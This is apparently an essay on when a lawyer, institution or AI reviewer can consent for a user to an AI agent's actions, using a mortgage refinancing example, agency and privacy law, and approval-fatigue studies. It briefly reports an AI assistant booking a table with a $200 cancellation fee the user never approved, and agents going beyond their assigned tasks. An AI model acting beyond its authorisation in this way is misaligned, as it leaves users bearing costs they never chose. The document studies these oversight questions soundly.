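# When an expert can consent for a user to what an AI agent does

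## What consent to an AI agent's actions is meant to protect

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a user, works out the steps and carries them out, which can include buying, signing, borrowing or sharing data. The user bears the consequences, so the usual safeguard is to tell the user what matters about an action (disclosure) and ask them to agree to it (consent). This works for users who have time to read the disclosure and can understand it. Many users don't or can't, and one response is to give the disclosure to a lawyer, an institution or another AI system that is better equipped to understand it. A person, institution or system that receives the disclosure or gives consent in the user's place is the user's representative. Whether a representative is an adequate substitute depends on what the consent was meant to achieve.

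### One refinancing, three acts of consent

Suppose a homeowner owes $240,000 on a mortgage with 20 years left at 7%, and asks an AI agent to refinance it with a better loan. Mortgage firms are already automating their side of this work. *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that help lenders cut application times and handle routine servicing, and *AI-mortgage broker Ralo opens, raises $2.9M of capital* (Finkelstein, 2026) describes a broker that uses AI for the entire process, without commissioned loan officers. An agent on the borrower's side would gather bank records and proof of income, send them to several lenders, compare the offers, sign for one and pay off the old loan.

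Authorisation is consent to the agent taking an action, or a class of actions. Here the homeowner lets the agent pull records from one bank and send them to another lender. Acceptance is consent to the terms of the counterparty, here the new lender, and forms the contract that sets the rate, fees and any penalty for paying early. Waiver is informed consent to a risk or a conflict of interest that the homeowner could have refused. For example, the homeowner may learn that the provider (the company that offers the agent) earns a referral fee from one of the lenders, and decide to go ahead anyway. A single tap on "approve" can give all three kinds of consent, which is one reason people confuse them.

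Disclosure serves a different purpose in authorisation, acceptance and waiver. For authorisation, it has to convey an action's effects, and describing the next step may not be enough. Usable-security research has long shown that people approve things they cannot evaluate; *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that, with agents, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. "Send bank statements to lender C" looks harmless until the homeowner learns that lender C is the fourth to receive them and that the first three still have their copies. For acceptance, disclosure lets the borrower compare terms, but a contract can generally bind someone who never read it. There is no waiver without disclosure, because nobody can give informed consent to a referral fee they have never heard of.

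### Bad deals, the right to decide, and who answers

One purpose of consent is to catch bad deals. Before an agent signs a mortgage for a homeowner, someone reviews it and stops the agent if the fee is absurd or the lender is a fraud. This takes skill, and there is no reason to think the homeowner has more of it than a mortgage lawyer.

Consent also respects a person's right to decide, and an expert's skill matters less for this purpose. Suppose a homeowner has two offers to refinance a mortgage, both at 6%, ignoring fees. The 20-year loan lowers the monthly payment from about $1,861 to $1,719 and the total paid by some $34,000. The 30-year loan lowers the payment to $1,439 but raises the total by about $71,000, because the debt runs ten years longer. An expert can work this out quickly and would catch a salesman who presented the longer loan as a plain saving. But a household about to lose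 one of its two incomes may well prefer to pay $422 less a month now, even if it pays $71,000 more in total. A representative who always picked the lower total would protect the homeowner well against bad deals, but would still take the decision away from the person who has to live with it.

The third purpose is to assign responsibility. Consent leaves a record of who agreed to what, and so of who bears the loss. *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026), an opinion article by the head of a nonprofit concerned with AI governance, describes an investor who asked an AI assistant to find open dinner reservations. The assistant booked a table, and the investor faced a $200 cancellation fee that he had never approved. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains that in most European civil law systems, an act beyond the agent's authority generally does not bind the user unless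 the merchant could reasonably rely on the appearance of authority. The user's claim is then against the provider. If the investor had approved the booking without noticing the fee, it would have been much harder to argue that the assistant had exceeded its authority. An approval can therefore shift a loss onto the user even when it caught no mistake and expressed no real choice.

### What people do when someone asks them

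The best-known evidence on whether people read contract terms comes from software licences. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. One or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In an earlier draft (2009), which used a smaller sample, the median time on a software retailer's licence was 29 seconds, while the average licence ran to 2,277 words, or eight to ten minutes of reading. The draft also found that people opened licences somewhat more often when they had more reason for suspicion, as with free software from little-known firms. A mortgage is a bigger commitment than a word processor, so the homeowner will probably read for more than 29 seconds, but these figures don't show how much more.

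The same research suggests that too few shoppers read the terms to protect those who don't. Economists call the idea that they could the informed-minority hypothesis. It holds that if a seller cannot tell readers from non-readers, and would lose enough readers by offering harsh terms, it will offer decent terms to everyone. US courts have relied on this hypothesis when enforcing standard terms. In their draft, Bakos and colleagues roughly estimated from the price of software support that a seller would have to fear losing readers who made up about 20% of shoppers, some 200 times the share of readers they observed.

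AI agents typically ask for consent with a permission prompt, stopping to ask whether they may run a command or send a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts in its coding agent. That rate alone is little evidence that users approve out of fatigue, since most requests are routine. OpenAI has a separate AI system that reviews its coding agent's riskier requests, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of them, even though it doesn't get tired.

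A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether people block it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be narrower in ordinary use, because the testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic sells the reviewer. Those caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily. The decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

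People do better in other settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Those who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They also treated actions differently, as 30 of 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Yan used only 18 prompts and described each action in plain language, which may account for much of the difference from the coding study. Coding prompts often show a command without explaining its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, of which 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved users who had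 switched approval off altogether.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action that overreached, they approved it two times in three, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action. They did not reliably feel less in control. By Yan's measure, they kept the choice but used it badly. However, the measure counts anything outside the assigned task as overreach, and a person who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it.

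A much smaller study supports the same conclusion. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a trial of a system that lets users set the scope of each permission. Of its 16 participants, 3 said they read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Yet all 16 preferred their own scoped permission to an AI reviewer's judgment when the two conflicted. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and recruited through mailing lists and LinkedIn. Still, it seems that people who don't read the prompts want to make the final decision, and a representative who is better at spotting danger does not let them do that.

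### Why anyone wants a substitute

Letting an expert consent for the user is attractive partly because of the expert's skill and partly because there are so many actions to approve. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Trębacz and colleagues count 720 that would have interrupted a user under manual approval, compared with 3 that did with the AI reviewer in place. Asking users more often doesn't solve the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and cannot be taken as evidence of growing trust. Asking once, at the start, doesn't work either. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, points out that the usual model of consent is a single event for a stated purpose,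 while an agent's task branches, fails, retries and brings in other services. For example, an agent that tries one restaurant and then another has already given the first one the user's address.

AI review has begun to replace users' own review, at least for authorisation. In August 2026 Anthropic announced AI review as the default for most individual and team users of its coding agent, and in October it said it would extend the default to most of its apps. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to the same announcement, users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. People can form an opinion about a plan, so the homeowner might do well to choose between a 20-year and a 30-year loan and leave the prepayment clause to somebody else.

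### Three positions

Rida, writing about European law, says that the party who consents is "always a person," since software has no will or legal personality and either conveys someone's agreement or fails to. Rida does allow a human representative with proper authority, so a lawyer could still sign for the homeowner. A stricter rule would require the homeowner to consent personally, and someone might want that for a decision like the thirty-year loan. Rida also warns against expecting more expertise from consumers merely because they have an AI assistant, which would make that help a reason to withdraw protection. But a reflexive click like the ones Anthropic's testers gave can satisfy a rule that a person must consent. Rida responds that the business that designed the interface should be responsible for a click it obtained by deception or pressure.

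Others think an expert's consent is as good as the user's, or better. The legal scholars Arbel and Becher made an early case for this in The Regulatory Review's *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, arguing that machines could read the terms that people don't. The detection figures above support them, and if enough buyers used such readers and refused bad terms, they might become the informed minority that is now missing. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) answers the worry about autonomy by treating delegation to an AI agent as itself an exercise of the user's autonomy. But that argument holds only while the agent stays within the scope and purposes the user set. The detection figures, meanwhile, come from commands that almost anyone would call dangerous once they understood them, and people don't agree that widely about how long a mortgage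 should run.

On a third view, an expert's consent counts only if certain conditions are met. Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that disclosure works only for consumers who have alternatives and the time, attention and skill to weigh what they are told. They would impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind AI agents and still require the user's own consent for certain high-stakes actions. According to Jenkins and colleagues, anyone overseeing an agent needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for when something goes wrong. Financial law has long used a similar idea, withholding some protections from buyers who legally qualify as expert or expertly advised. However, somebody has to verify the conditions, and a homeowner who can't judge a loan may not be able to judge a lawyer either.

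Much of the disagreement is about whether a decision has a right answer that doesn't depend on who the user is. The case for an expert is strong when there is such an answer, as with a fake lender or a hidden fee. For other decisions, the expert needs instructions from the user, and the conditions have to ensure that the user gives them and the expert follows them. The third view is the most useful to a designer because it lets them handle the two kinds of decision differently within the same transaction.

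Three kinds of representative could plausibly consent for a user. A lawyer or other professional adviser acts for a particular client. An institution, such as an employer choosing a service for its staff, agrees terms once on behalf of many people. An AI representative is an AI system that reviews or approves what the AI agent proposes to do. The same checks apply to all three, in the same order. The first is authority, which means that the law lets someone else give this consent and that a record (the mandate) shows what the representative may do, up to what limit and for how long. Authority comes first because even an expert, independent adviser cannot accept a loan for a homeowner who never authorized it. The next checks are whether the representative understands this particular deal, whether the terms of appointment allow its expertise to count as the user's, and whether it is independent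 of the provider and the counterparty.

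## Checking whether anyone else may consent, and recording the authority

The law lets a representative consent to most contracts in the user's place. These rules come from the law of agency, which calls a person who acts for someone else an "agent", but "representative" avoids confusion with AI agents. Whether a representative may decide for the user about the use of personal data varies by country and can depend on whether the representative is agreeing or refusing.

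### How a representative binds the user

Suppose the homeowner hires a lawyer to handle the refinancing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US agency law that courts often follow, gives the test for actual authority: the lawyer has it for a step if the homeowner's words or conduct would lead a reasonable lawyer to believe that the homeowner wants that step taken. An instruction to close the loan with lender B covers ordinary steps such as asking the old lender for a payoff figure, but not borrowing an extra $50,000 in cash. Many US states also require written authority for any contract that must be in writing, such as a mortgage, so a lender will usually want to see a power of attorney.

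Apparent authority protects the counterparty when the user's private instructions differ from what the counterparty has seen. For example, the homeowner might show the lender a power of attorney that lets the lawyer sign at any interest rate, then privately tell the lawyer to refuse anything above 6%. If the lawyer signs at 6.25%, the lender can generally hold the homeowner to the loan, and the homeowner has to seek compensation from the lawyer. The lender's belief that the lawyer has authority must come from something the homeowner said or did. Neither a lawyer nor an AI agent can create authority just by claiming to have it.

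Ratification is approval after the fact. The investor whose AI assistant booked a table with a $200 cancellation fee could have ratified the booking by turning up for dinner. But ratification requires knowledge of the material facts, so if he had thanked the assistant without hearing about the fee, he could argue that he had not ratified the booking. The law firm Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* recommends that an AI agent pause and show the user a website's terms before accepting them or, at minimum, record the terms and show them afterwards. Showing them afterwards gives a user who keeps the goods the knowledge that ratification requires, but it does little for a user who can no longer cancel a booking for free.

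### When telling the representative counts as telling the user

A user can lose the right to complain about a term they knew nothing about. Under the rule of imputed knowledge, the law treats a person as knowing what their representative knows, or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the representative's work for them. Suppose the lender emails the homeowner's lawyer to say that repaying the loan within two years carries a penalty of 2% of the balance, up to $4,800. The lawyer forgets to pass this on, and the homeowner sells the house after 18 months. The homeowner can't avoid the penalty by showing that nobody mentioned it, and is left with a claim against the lawyer.

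The rule lets a lender deal with a lawyer without checking that every message reached the client. It also stops people from avoiding inconvenient facts by having a representative learn them instead. But a lawyer's knowledge doesn't count as the client's if the lawyer owes someone else a duty to keep it secret, and the homeowner isn't treated as knowing what a lawyer hired only for the mortgage knows about an unrelated tax dispute.

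Imputed knowledge gives disclosure to a representative strong legal effect, but it serves only some of the purposes of consent. It settles who bears the loss, and the lawyer may well catch a bad term. However, a homeowner who "knows" about a referral fee only because the lawyer knows has not chosen to put up with it. So even where imputed knowledge is enough for acceptance of a contract, it is a poor basis for a waiver, which depends on informed consent.

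There is an exception for a representative who acts against the user. If the lawyer takes a secret payment from the lender to steer the homeowner into a bad loan, the lender can't defend itself by saying the lawyer knew everything. Rida describes a similar principle in European civil law, where authority fails if the representative abuses it and the other side knows. The US exception is narrow. Under the Restatement, it applies only if the representative intends to act solely for themselves or for someone other than the user. Even then, a counterparty can rely on the representative's knowledge if it dealt with the user in good faith or if the user knowingly kept the deal. A lawyer who earns a referral fee but also tries to find a decent loan probably falls outside the exception. The homeowner is then held to what that lawyer knew, which is a good reason to check for conflicts of interest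 before appointing anyone.

The law is less clear when software reads the terms, partly because courts may not accept that software can be a legal agent. *Contracting By Agent* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, points out that companies usually defend harsh online terms by saying the user had a chance to read them. That defence is weaker when an AI agent went through the checkout and the user never saw the page. If a human representative had read the page, the company could argue that the representative's knowledge counts as the user's (imputed knowledge). FBT Gibbons still expects courts to be reluctant to strike down standard terms on this ground.

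### Where privacy law shortens the list

The refinancing also involves sending bank records to lenders, and privacy law can be stricter about who may agree to this. For example, the California Consumer Privacy Act lets a consumer authorise another person to opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, and a business can ask that person for the consumer's signed permission. But consent must come from the consumer or from the consumer's legal guardian, someone with power of attorney, or a conservator (a person whom a court appoints to manage an adult's affairs). A privacy service with an ordinary signed permission can therefore stop a company from selling the homeowner's data, but it can't consent to the company selling it again. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer a setting that automatically sends websites an opt-out signal.

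In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be a specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's own wishes. It lets parents consent for young children online but has no general rule on whether an adult can appoint someone to consent for them. It also lets people object to some uses of their data by automated means. The Digital Omnibus, a reform package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would go further by making most websites accept both consent and refusal as machine-readable signals. It was still a proposal when European and German data protection authorities debated it in June 2026, according to iubenda's *AI agents are shopping on your behalf* (2026). Websites would have two years to comply after it became law. Automated consent would still have to be specific and informed, which is hard to achieve with a setting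 chosen months earlier.

iubenda, which sells consent-management software, notes that there is no established way for a customer's earlier consent on a merchant's website to carry over to their AI agent. It recommends that merchants treat a purchase by an AI agent as carrying no consent to anything beyond what the order requires, such as payment and delivery. The UK's data protection regulator warned in January 2026 that explicit consent, where the law demands it, may be difficult to obtain when AI agents are involved.

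India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets people give, review and withdraw consent through a consent manager, a company registered with the country's data protection board. A consent manager gives people one place to make and record their decisions, but nothing in the definition clearly lets it decide for them. Rules published in November 2025 require it to have a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, act as a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty of loyalty) for the people it serves, avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that use their data, and keep consent records for at least seven years. It cannot subcontract these obligations. The published timetable set November 2026 for registration to begin and May 2027 for most businesses' duties, so there is no track record yet.

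In the United States, the dispute is about who counts as a "representative" when someone asks a bank for a customer's data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform law after the 2008 crisis, gives consumers a right to their financial data and defines "consumer" to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that let budgeting apps and other third parties qualify as representatives if they followed certain procedures. The CFPB estimated that more than 100 million consumers had already shared data through third parties.

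The head of the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group, told Congress that the rule "stretched the definition of 'consumer' past its breaking point", as PYMNTS reports. The financial technology trade group FDATA instead wants a broad definition and argues that consumers have a right to designate representatives to access their data. In its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the CFPB asked whether a representative must be a fiduciary. Agents and trustees both owe fiduciary duties, so "representative", which is listed with them, may imply those duties too. But if it does, it is hard to see what the word adds to "agent", and the CFPB also asked about that.

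A fiduciary requirement would mean that any company collecting the homeowner's bank records under this right had to put the homeowner's interests first. It could also leave fewer companies able to do the job. In October 2025 a federal court barred the CFPB from enforcing the 2024 rule while the agency reconsidered it. By August 2026 the agency had sent a replacement to the White House for review without publishing the text, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The 2024 rule allowed a broad range of third parties to collect data, but each had to obtain the consumer's own express informed consent in a signed disclosure.

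### Is it easier to refuse for someone than to agree?

California's law and the US data rule suggest that the law lets representatives refuse more readily than agree. The GDPR's provision for automated objections and iubenda's advice to treat an AI agent's silence as a refusal also fit this pattern. The Digital Omnibus fits less well, as does India, where people can use the same consent manager to give or refuse consent. Ordinary contract law doesn't fit at all, since a lawyer with a power of attorney can accept a mortgage as easily as decline one.

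In medicine, the pattern can reverse, so that refusing treatment for someone else is harder than accepting it. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court let Missouri require clear and convincing evidence of an incapacitated patient's wishes before her family could have her feeding tube removed, because removing it would end her life.

The better predictor seems to be which answer is easier to undo. Someone who opts out of data sales can opt back in tomorrow, while nobody can reliably recall data that a company has already sold. Refusing a loan is harder to classify. If the homeowner's representative turns down the 20-year offer at 6% and rates rise before another offer arrives, the homeowner may keep paying $142 more a month than necessary. A sensible design would let the representative give whichever answer the user can easily reverse and refer the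 other to the user. For the refinancing, the representative could ask a lender to extend an offer but let only the homeowner reject the last good one.

### What to write in a mandate

Even where the law lets a representative consent for the user, somebody has to be able to check what the user authorised. A mandate for "refinancing my mortgage" leaves almost everything unspecified. A homeowner could give the representative a more precise mandate.

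| Field | Example entry for the refinancing |
|---|---|
| Action | Compare fixed-rate offers from lenders A, B and C and accept one. Keep the term at 20 years and take no extra cash. |
| Spending cap | Loan of no more than $240,000, rate of no more than 6%, total fees of no more than $5,000. |
| Expiry | 30 days after signature, or when one loan closes if that happens sooner. |
| Sub-delegation | One named service may collect bank statements. It may not pass the task on. |
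| Revocation | The homeowner can cancel by app or phone. The representative must tell the lenders and the collection service, and confirm that they have stopped. |
| Log | What the homeowner asked for, what the representative assumed, and which terms it saw and accepted. |

The action field has to cover the terms of a deal as well as its subject. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a household shopping agent that buys an equivalent replacement for a product, but the merchant's terms make the purchase a subscription. The user authorised the product but never considered a recurring charge. The more discretion an AI agent has over merchants, substitutes and timing, the harder it is to argue that the user agreed to the deal it made. Securities rules treat a similar problem strictly and require a buyer to acknowledge their representative for each deal.

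Google's Agent Payments Protocol shows how a payment system can record an action. In the version published in September 2025, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" with the exact goods and price. A user who will be away signs an "intent mandate" in advance. This includes a plain-language description of what the user wants, and it can also list permitted merchants and products, require that purchases be refundable, and set an expiry date. The digital signature lets others check that the user approved the mandate and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the user understood it. The AI agent writes the description for the user to confirm, so if the agent misunderstands the request and the user doesn't notice, the user signs an incorrect description.

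A spending cap has to apply to the right amount. If the homeowner capped only the monthly payment at $1,750, both the 20-year loan at $1,719 and the 30-year loan at $1,439 would qualify, although the longer loan costs about $105,000 more in total. Caps on everyday purchases can be too loose or hard to enforce. In Rida's example, a European digital identity wallet attestation, which is a signed electronic statement that a merchant can verify, records that one party may purchase up to €100 on behalf of another. If that limit applies to each purchase, an AI agent could spend €1,000 across ten shops without exceeding it. If it applies to the total, no single shop can tell how much the agent has already spent elsewhere, so enforcing it requires someone who sees every purchase, such as the user's bank.

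EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026, and some of the attestations it can hold have the same legal effect as paper documents. An attestation doesn't replace the separate identity check that payments law requires when money moves. It also doesn't specify what happens when an agent reaches the limit of its authority. The UK's data protection regulator describes a simple arrangement in which an AI agent can buy things up to a set amount and has to ask before spending more.

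Expiry limits the damage if the price or the merchant's terms change before an AI agent acts, which may be weeks after it receives its instructions. A 30-day mandate gives the homeowner's representative time to compare lenders, but an authorisation to buy concert tickets might need to last only an hour. An authorisation should also end when the task is complete. Otherwise, an AI agent that has refinanced the loan might find a slightly better rate the following week and start again.

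Agency law generally requires a representative to get the user's permission before handing work to someone else. AI agents routinely hand work on, since one task may involve a search service, a payment service and several other AI agents. Spain's data protection authority expects businesses to map this chain and identify who is responsible for the data at each step, according to iubenda's summary of the authority's 71-page guide. A mandate should name who may join the chain and give each later agent no more power than its task requires. For example, a service that collects bank statements doesn't need permission to apply for a loan.

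### When a cancellation fails to reach later agents

In *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of who should control AI agents' use of online accounts, Zhang and Xu (2026) include revocability in their definition of delegated authority. But a cancel button may cancel much less than the user expects. Suppose the homeowner authorises an AI agent on Monday, and the agent gives a document service a digital key to the homeowner's bank records that is valid for 30 days. On Wednesday the homeowner cancels the agent's access. If nobody notifies the document service or the bank, and the bank checks only that a key is genuine and unexpired, the document service can keep collecting records for another 28 days.

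Two common remedies are for the issuer to make keys expire quickly, so that a forgotten one works for a day at most, and for the bank to check a list of cancelled keys each time someone uses one. The technical framework for European wallets allows either attestations that last no more than 24 hours or longer-lasting ones whose status a merchant can look up. Short-lived keys need constant renewal, and a live check can fail if the list is offline. In either case, cancelling the first AI agent's authority should also cancel every key that depends on it.

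The law has a similar gap. Cancelling a mandate ends the representative's actual authority once the representative learns of it, but apparent authority can last until the counterparty has reason to know of the cancellation. A lender that saw the power of attorney and never heard about the cancellation may still be able to hold the homeowner to a loan, so the homeowner has to make sure the lenders hear too. Cancellation also doesn't retrieve data already shared. Spain's authority says people should be able to change or withdraw consent even when their data is spread across several organisations, but doing so means contacting each organisation that holds a copy.

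People other than the user may need to stop an AI agent. A safe agent may start to behave differently after a software update or a connection to a new service. Jenkins and colleagues say researchers still need to determine who has the authority to suspend or revoke approval in such cases. Until there is a standard answer, the mandate could name someone who can suspend the agent when the user is unavailable.

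People can use the log to settle a dispute about any of these fields. FBT Gibbons recommends separate entries for the user's instructions, the system's own inferences, the merchant's terms and the AI agent's final acceptance. Suppose the homeowner asked for "a lower payment", the representative took this to mean a longer loan, and the lender presented a 30-year contract. A log that records only "loan accepted" would hide the misunderstanding. The log should also contain the terms as they stood at the time of acceptance, because a link to the lender's website may lead to a newer version. In March 2026, four UK regulators jointly told organisations to expect to show who authorised what, when and against which data.

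A log this detailed can create a privacy problem, since in the refinancing it could contain the homeowner's income, debts and spending. Jenkins and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability can turn into surveillance, and suggest layered logs that show each reader only what they need. The lender might see proof of authority and the accepted terms, while the homeowner and a court could also see the instructions and inferences.

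A valid mandate also doesn't oblige a website to admit the AI agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser assistant that shops through customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that Amazon had not authorised the access even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on August 4. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, while the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore decided that the user was accessing the site under US anti-hacking law. The ruling is narrow and leaves Amazon free to enforce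 its terms of service, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later accusing Perplexity of misleading the court, and that it had just blocked Meta's AI assistant Muse for breaching terms that Amazon's customers had accepted. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues for a strong presumption that users may delegate any access they already have. Zhang and Xu would protect only AI agents that meet verifiable standards for authorisation, security and auditing, and let platforms refuse the rest. Neither proposal is law, so a user can give an AI agent a valid mandate and still break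 a website's terms by using it there.

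## Testing whether the representative understands the deal: lessons from finance

A mandate can prove that a lawyer may sign a loan for the homeowner without showing that the lawyer understands the loan. Securities regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1930s. Companies that sell shares and bonds generally have to give buyers detailed disclosures, but they can often skip this when the law presumes that the buyers can look after themselves. A rule that removes a protection for this reason is called a sophistication exemption. Regulators who write one have to decide what counts as evidence of understanding, and so does anyone who lets a representative receive disclosure in a user's place.

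### How a question about information became a test of wealth

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company must register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them to the public. The Act exempts sales that do not involve a public offering. Ralston Purina, which made animal feed and cereal, relied on this exemption to sell unregistered stock to its staff. It sold nearly $2 million worth over four years, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ralston Purina Co*. The company called the buyers "key employees", but they included a bakeshop foreman, an electrician and a stenographer.

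The company lost in *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co* (1953), where the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exemption covers only sales to people who don't need the Act's protection because they can fend for themselves. The Court also required the seller to prove that its buyers had access to the kind of information that registration would have disclosed. Even a clever electrician would have needed protection without access to the company's accounts.

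This test was sensible but hard to apply in advance. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts in a history of the exemption that the SEC tried to clarify it in 1962 but ended up telling companies to consider all the surrounding circumstances. Under a 1974 rule, a buyer had to either know enough about finance to evaluate the investment or be able to afford to lose the money. Buyers still had to have access to the information a registration would contain.

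In 1982 the SEC replaced much of this with income and wealth thresholds. A person is now an accredited investor if they earned more than $200,000 in each of the past two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse or partner, and expect to earn as much this year. They also qualify if their net worth, excluding their main home, is above $1 million. A company that sells only to accredited investors under the SEC's main private-offering rule can raise any amount without giving them any particular disclosure. It can also sell to up to 35 people who are not accredited but can evaluate the investment, alone or with the help of a "purchaser representative". But it must then give those buyers disclosures similar to those in a public offering, so companies rarely do this.

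Institutions can qualify for a higher tier, the qualified institutional buyer. Since 1990, this has generally meant an institution that owns or invests at least $100 million in securities from issuers outside its own corporate group. Holders of unregistered securities can resell them to such buyers without registering the sale. An institution that meets the threshold is large and probably employs professionals, but the test doesn't require any of them to have studied the security on offer.

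Far more people now pass the individual test, and so count as sophisticated, than in the 1980s, mainly because the SEC has never raised the dollar thresholds to match inflation. Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog, reports an SEC staff estimate that 24.3 million households, or 18.5%, qualified in 2022. In 1983, 1.51 million did, or about 1.8%. Had the thresholds kept up with inflation, they would have been about $3.04 million in net worth and $607,568 in individual income by 2022, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Issues Staff Report On Accredited Investor Definition* (2024). Cozen O'Connor's *Recent SEC Review of Accredited Investor Definition* notes that SEC staff expect 30% of households to qualify by 2032 if the thresholds stay the same.

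In *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*, Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,392 US adults for the SEC. They estimated that 12.6% of individuals qualified as accredited investors, most of them through net worth. On an 11-question true-or-false test about mutual funds, accredited investors averaged 5.9 correct answers, compared with 3.7 for other investors. Someone who guessed every answer would average 5.5, although the survey also offered "don't know", which counted as wrong. The two groups' scores overlapped enough that, if they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-accredited investor would outscore a randomly chosen accredited one roughly a quarter of the time.

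So wealth is some indication of knowledge, but it is a poor way to judge one person. Accredited investors were also more likely to say that somebody had talked them into an investment by promising high or guaranteed returns (16.6% against 10.1%). This is only a rough measure of exposure to fraud, since a "yes" could also describe an ordinary savings product, and richer people presumably receive more sales pitches.

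Another argument for a wealth test, that a rich buyer can survive a mistake, doesn't apply to a representative. If a wealthy lawyer approves a bad mortgage, the homeowner still has to make the payments. The lawyer's wealth or insurance can compensate the homeowner only if the homeowner can win a claim against the lawyer, and it doesn't show whether the lawyer understood the loan.

### FINRA's test looks at the particular deal

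The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, has a rule much closer to what a user needs. A broker who recommends an investment must normally have reason to believe that it suits the particular customer. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* relaxes this duty for institutional accounts, which include banks, insurers and investment funds. Other investors qualify only if they have at least $50 million in assets, according to CertFuel's *The Institutional-Customer Exemption (Rule 2111(b))*, a study guide for brokers.

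Even if the customer is large enough, the broker must reasonably believe that it can evaluate investment risks independently, both in general and for the transaction in question. The customer must also state that it is exercising independent judgement about the broker's recommendations. Independent judgement here means that the customer makes up its own mind. Someone with financial ties to the seller might still do that, so freedom from such ties needs a separate check.

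If the customer has delegated its decisions to an agent, such as an investment adviser or a bank's trust department, the broker applies both tests to that agent. The homeowner's lawyer would have to understand this mortgage and actually assess it, whatever the homeowner knows about mortgages. The broker must still understand what it recommends, have reason to think the investment would suit at least some investors, and avoid recommending excessive trading.

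The statement of independent judgement is the weak part, because a customer can make it once for all future transactions. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, produced a simple certificate for customers to sign. Signing a form that covers all future deals is about as informative as tapping "always allow". But the broker still needs its own reasonable basis for believing that the customer can judge the risk.

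FINRA's older guidance, *IM-2310-3. Suitability Obligations to Institutional Customers*, gives a better idea of what a reasonable basis might involve. It took effect in 1996, and the current rule has since replaced it. The guidance warned that a generally capable institution may not understand a particular type of instrument, especially one that is new or much more volatile than its usual investments. It told brokers to consider the customer's experience with that type of instrument and whether the customer could work out how market changes would affect it. It also recognized that a customer who needed help at first might understand the investment by the time it made a decision.

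To assess whether a customer was exercising independent judgement, a broker could look at whether the customer habitually accepted the broker's recommendations, whether the customer got ideas from other professionals, and how much the broker knew about the rest of the customer's portfolio. None of these factors was decisive. For example, a customer might accept every recommendation because all of them were good.

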